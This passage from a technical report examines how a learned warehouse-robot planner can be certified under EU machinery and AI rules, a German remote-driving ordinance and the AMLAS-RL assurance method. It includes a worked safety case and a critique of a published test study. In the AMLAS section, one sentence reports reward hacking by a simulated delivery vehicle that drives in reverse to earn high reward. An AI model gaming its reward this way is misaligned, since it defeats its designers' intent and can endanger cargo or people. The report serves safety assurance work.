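The robot can legally restart automatically after an outage if this creates no hazard, so a person does not have to release it every time. The section on network failures gives no figures for latency or loss, so the manufacturer has to derive them from the risk assessment.

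The Regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning. A planner with fixed weights does not change after the sale, but its behaviour did evolve in training, so a manufacturer could argue that the requirement does or does not apply. If a conventional function stops the robot and the planner has no safety function, the planner is unlikely to need this assessment.

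A similar question is whether retraining counts as a "substantial modification". The term covers physical or digital changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that create a new hazard or increase a risk, and that make certain kinds of new protective measures necessary. Planned retraining for a new type of pallet would probably not qualify, even though it can invalidate most of the old tests. The assessor's standards may therefore require far more retesting than this definition suggests.

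### Attackers and prEN 50742

The table of contents in Lexaris' *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) lists a section of the Regulation called "Protection against corruption". Corruption here means accidental or deliberate damage to data or software. The draft standard prEN 50742 has the same phrase in its title and would supply the technical details.

The draft sorts systems into levels according to the harm that manipulation could cause, how exposed the system is and how capable an attacker it must withstand. Beuster and colleagues describe them as follows:

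| Level | Situation | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Isolated system, or no effect on safety | No specific security measures |
| 1 | Accidental or low-effort interference | Basic integrity checks and controlled access |
| 2 | Deliberate manipulation by a moderately capable attacker | Authenticated access, protected data, a record of changes |
| 3 | Sophisticated attacker, highly connected system | Several layers of defence, strong cryptography, monitoring |
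| 4 | Very high exposure and critical consequences | The highest degree of assurance |

The warehouse robot probably belongs at level 2, because someone in the car park could reach its Wi-Fi with ordinary equipment. A SIL would not show this, because it limits failures, not attacks.

Beuster and colleagues write that the draft mandates cryptography, but a draft is not binding. Even a finished European standard is normally only one way to satisfy a regulation, although usually the easiest. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that until such standards exist, manufacturers must still carry out risk assessments based on current technical standards. To avoid liability, they must also consider the state of science and technology. For a robot on Wi-Fi, it would be hard to argue that this does not include message authentication.

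### The AI Act and its new dates

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. It mentions technical redundancy, including backup plans, as one way to achieve this. A lost message is such a fault, but the article sets no limit on message loss.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. It postpones them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products as a safety component, according to a summary by the European Parliament. The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component.

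It is less clear how much of the Act will apply directly to machines. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists machinery among the products with the 2028 date. Taylor Wessing, writing in May before the final adoption, saw industrial AI clearly shifting towards each sector's product-safety law. Both can be true if the Machinery Regulation takes over most of the requirements. Either way, a manufacturer planning a robot for 2028 should prepare evidence of how it handles lost and late data, since the Machinery Regulation already requires a safe reaction to both.

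### Germany's rule for a lost link

Germany has gone further for remotely driven cars, trucks and buses. Its ordinance, *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), applies from 1 December 2025 to 30 November 2030. It limits remote driving to 80 km/h and requires backup for the data connection. The manufacturer must present a safety concept under both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 that covers the risks of latency, so those risks must be addressed whether or not a slow link counts as a fault.

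The delay from the vehicle's camera to the driver's screen, plus the delay of the commands on the way back, may total 0.2 seconds. If the total delay $t$ is longer, the system must calculate a lower speed and display it to the driver:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v \cdot \frac{0.2\ \text{s}}{t}$$

For a car travelling at 50 km/h with a delay of 0.25 seconds, the new speed is 40 km/h, at which the car still covers 2.8 m during the delay. If the delay is still 0.25 seconds when the car reaches 40 km/h, the system repeats the calculation and lowers the speed to 32 km/h. After five rounds, the car is down to 16 km/h. A link that stays slow therefore brings the car close to a standstill, even if the delay never increases.

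For the warehouse robot at 2 m/s, the same rule would allow 0.4 m of driving during the delay. With a delay of 0.6 seconds, the robot would have to slow to 0.67 m/s. Like the simple data-age formula for racks, the rule leaves out how far people move during the delay.

If an essential connection fails, the vehicle must detect the failure by itself and reach a "minimal-risk state" without endangering others. It must stop in as safe a place as possible and switch on its hazard lights. Stopping in the middle lane of a ring road, as some of Baidu's taxis did in Wuhan, would be hard to reconcile with this requirement if the vehicle could have reached the roadside. The provisions on link loss set no deadline for detecting the failure, so the manufacturer chooses the watchdog time. Remote driving may resume only after someone has identified and removed the cause, which is much stricter than allowing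 an automatic restart.

The ordinance also requires an emergency braking system that is not functionally identical to the system that brings the vehicle to its minimal-risk state, presumably so that one design mistake does not disable both.

This ordinance defines remote driving as driving by a person outside the vehicle, so no learned controller can be approved as the remote driver. It does not exclude a learned component on board, such as one that looks for a safe place to stop. But the vehicle's keeper must report every change to the remote-driving system, and the vehicle may not return to public roads until the Federal Motor Transport Authority agrees. Each retraining of the component would presumably need that agreement.

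### AMLAS: evidence for a learned component

An assessor who has to judge a learned component needs more than its test score. AMLAS, a method that Hawkins and colleagues published in 2021, organizes the evidence in six stages. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, extend it to controllers that learn by trial and error, and call the result AMLAS-RL. For the warehouse planner, the stages could look like this:

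1. Engineers decide which safety requirements the planner must meet, for example keeping its distance from racks during gaps of up to two messages.
2. They translate these requirements into terms that the developers can implement and test.
3. They specify the data for training and testing, including the pattern of lost messages.
4. The developers train the planner, record their design choices and run their own tests.
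5. A separate team verifies the planner using a plan that the developers have not seen.
6. Engineers install the planner in the robot, test the whole system and log its errors.

Each stage produces evidence and a written argument that connects the evidence to a requirement. If a stage fails, the team returns to an earlier one.

The extension changes the third stage most. In ordinary machine learning, engineers can collect a dataset and inspect it before training begins. A controller that learns by trial and error creates its own data as it acts, so Imrie and colleagues replace the datasets with separate plans for training, internal testing and verification. They keep four criteria for data, which also suit a bad link:

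| Criterion | Application to the link |
|---|---|
| Relevance | The simulated robot receives messages in the same form and at the same rate as the real one |
| Accuracy | Simulated delays and burst lengths match the measured ones |
| Balance | Long gaps occur often enough for the planner to learn from them |
| Completeness | The conditions include congestion, blocked signals and the return of the link |

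Balance and accuracy conflict here because long gaps may be rare in reality. The training plan can include more long gaps than would really occur, but an estimate of the failure rate has to correct for the added ones.

The sixth stage also changes, because the error log has to record sequences of actions when a collision can result from a decision made several seconds earlier. The log can also reveal reward hacking, where a controller earns a high reward in an undesirable way. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a delivery vehicle that always drives in reverse, which could endanger its cargo.

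### A vehicle that passes its tests and then fails

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a delivery vehicle in a simulation with one obstacle and eight unsafe zones. The vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, collide in at most 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. It passed the developers' tests. The verification team then ran general tests and another 250 trials in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. They also checked a simplified mathematical model of its behaviour.

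| | Developers' test | General verification | Start near the obstacle | Mathematical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Collided | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Near the obstacle, the vehicle missed two of its three requirements. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the team should return to the third stage. This is a good argument for a separate verification team, because the developers' random starting positions had hidden the weakness.

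However, the numbers are weaker evidence than the method suggests. With 1,000 trials, the 95% confidence interval for a success rate of 60.2% is about 57% to 63%, so the developers had not shown that the true rate was above 60%. With 250 trials, the interval for 57.6% is about 51% to 64%, so the later failure on this requirement is also uncertain. An average of 15.9 time steps in unsafe zones also does not show that every mission stayed below 20.

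The mathematical model is still subject to this uncertainty, because the team estimated its probabilities from 5,000 simulated trials. The paper's formulas also swap the codes for "collided" and "reached the goal", so as written they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The results make sense only with the codes corrected, so this is probably a slip in the text, but an assessor would have to find such slips in a real safety case.

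The simulated sensors never lost a message, so the example provides no evidence on communication faults. Its collision limit of one mission in ten is an illustration, not a target for a real vehicle. AMLAS-RL helps an assessor find missing evidence, but the strength of the safety argument still depends on the tests.

### A safety case for the warehouse robot

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the warehouse robot, the top claim could be that communication errors on the link from the ceiling camera cause no more dangerous failures than the stopping function's SIL 2 target allows. The stated use would be this warehouse, where the robot travels no faster than 2 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s² or more, and people walk no faster than 1.5 m/s.

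The argument splits according to the eight communication errors in IEC 61784-3, with a separate branch for attacks:

| Error | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | A damaged message passes the checks at most once in $10^8$ hours | Checksum calculation, long-term record of damaged messages |
| Repetition, wrong order, insertion, masquerade, wrong address | The safety layer rejects the message | Certificate for the safety layer, injection of each error on the real link |
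| Loss and delay | The robot stops before it hits anything | Limit on data age, braking tests with a full load on a dusty floor, fault injection, proof for the stopping function |
| Deliberate manipulation | Nobody without the key can produce a valid message | Security assessment, procedures for storing and changing keys |

Every branch except loss and delay ends with the robot discarding a message. Discarding a message has the same effect as losing it, so those branches also depend on the robot reacting safely to loss. Even if a checksum catches every corrupted message, the robot could still hit someone while waiting for the next one.

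This is also where the safety case for the original design fails. With a tall load, the robot can't stop from 2 m/s for a person who walks towards it from 3 m away, however fresh the data. Without the load, it can brake at 2 m/s², and the data-age formula for people gives a limit of

$$\frac{3 - 1 - 1.5}{2 + 1.5} \approx 0.14\ \text{s}$$

The robot travels 1 m while braking, and the person walks 1.5 m in that time. After a single lost message the data can be 150 ms old, which is enough to invalidate the claim even if the safety layer is certified.

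The manufacturer has to give the robot its own sensor for people or make it drive much more slowly. With a tall load at 2 m/s, and 0.1 seconds between detection and braking, the sensor has to detect a person at

$$(2 + 1.5)\cdot 0.1 + 2 + 3 = 5.35\ \text{m}$$

where 2 m is the braking distance and 3 m is how far the person walks while the robot brakes. Certified laser scanners that stop a vehicle when somebody comes too close are already common in factories. With such a scanner, the stopping function no longer needs the Wi-Fi, and a lost message becomes mainly a problem of lost time.

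The weakest point is then probably the scanner's view rather than the radio, since a rack can hide a person until the last moment and a scanner that measures at ankle height may miss a load hanging over the aisle. The safety case therefore also needs a lower speed limit at the end of each aisle, and evidence that the robot obeys it when the radio link is down. The assessor should ask who checks these assumptions after approval, because somebody has to repeat the affected tests if the warehouse adds racks or changes its floor.

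### Certify the boundary or the network

In the design with the scanner, the manufacturer certifies a conventional boundary around the learned planner. Morikawa and Matsubara describe this as one of the most common safety measures. It lets the assessor use existing standards and avoid starting again when the planner changes. The assessor must still check that a retrained planner does not make the stopping function act much more often.

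The boundary only works if a conventional function can recognise the hazard and has a safe action available. A laser scanner can detect that something is in the way. It can't read a no-entry sign, and stopping does not help a drone in the air. For such tasks, some engineers would certify the learned component on its own evidence. Morikawa and Matsubara list four ways to do this, all of which have problems:

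| Evidence | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Three or more different networks check each other | They may make the same mistakes, and each may still need safety measures at the original SIL |
| An assessed development process | A good process does not prevent a learned component from giving wrong answers |
| A measured rate of dangerous failures | Low rates require enormous numbers of tests |
| A good record in use | Retraining or a different warehouse makes the record less relevant |

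They also examined four techniques for explaining a network's decisions and rated none fully adequate for any of the main activities a safety standard requires. Their assessment dates from 2020, and the techniques have developed since.

The deeper disagreement is about whether a failure probability makes sense for software. Pai explains that aviation guidelines deliberately avoid such probabilities for conventional software and rely instead on a rigorous development process. Pai's failure probability for learned models depends on how often each input occurs. Engineers would struggle to establish these frequencies on an unreliable link, because the inputs include patterns of lost messages, which change whenever somebody moves a rack or installs another access point.

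Pai's detector for no-entry signs shows the current limits of this approach. Its target is to miss at most two signs in 10,000. A network can reach that target only because the pilot also looks out for the signs, so a failed alert counts as minor, with a limit of one failure in 1,000 flight hours. If no pilot were watching, a missed sign would be more serious and the limit much stricter.

For the warehouse robot, the boundary is the better choice, because a scanner can detect people and stopping is usually safe. Evidence about the planner is still useful for setting the robot's speed and for showing that the planner does not trigger the scanner too often. For a machine that can't simply stop, the manufacturer may need both a boundary for the hazards that conventional code can detect and a statistical case for the rest. An assessor should ask how much of the total risk depends on the statistical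 case, and whether its test data included faults that occur on the real link.
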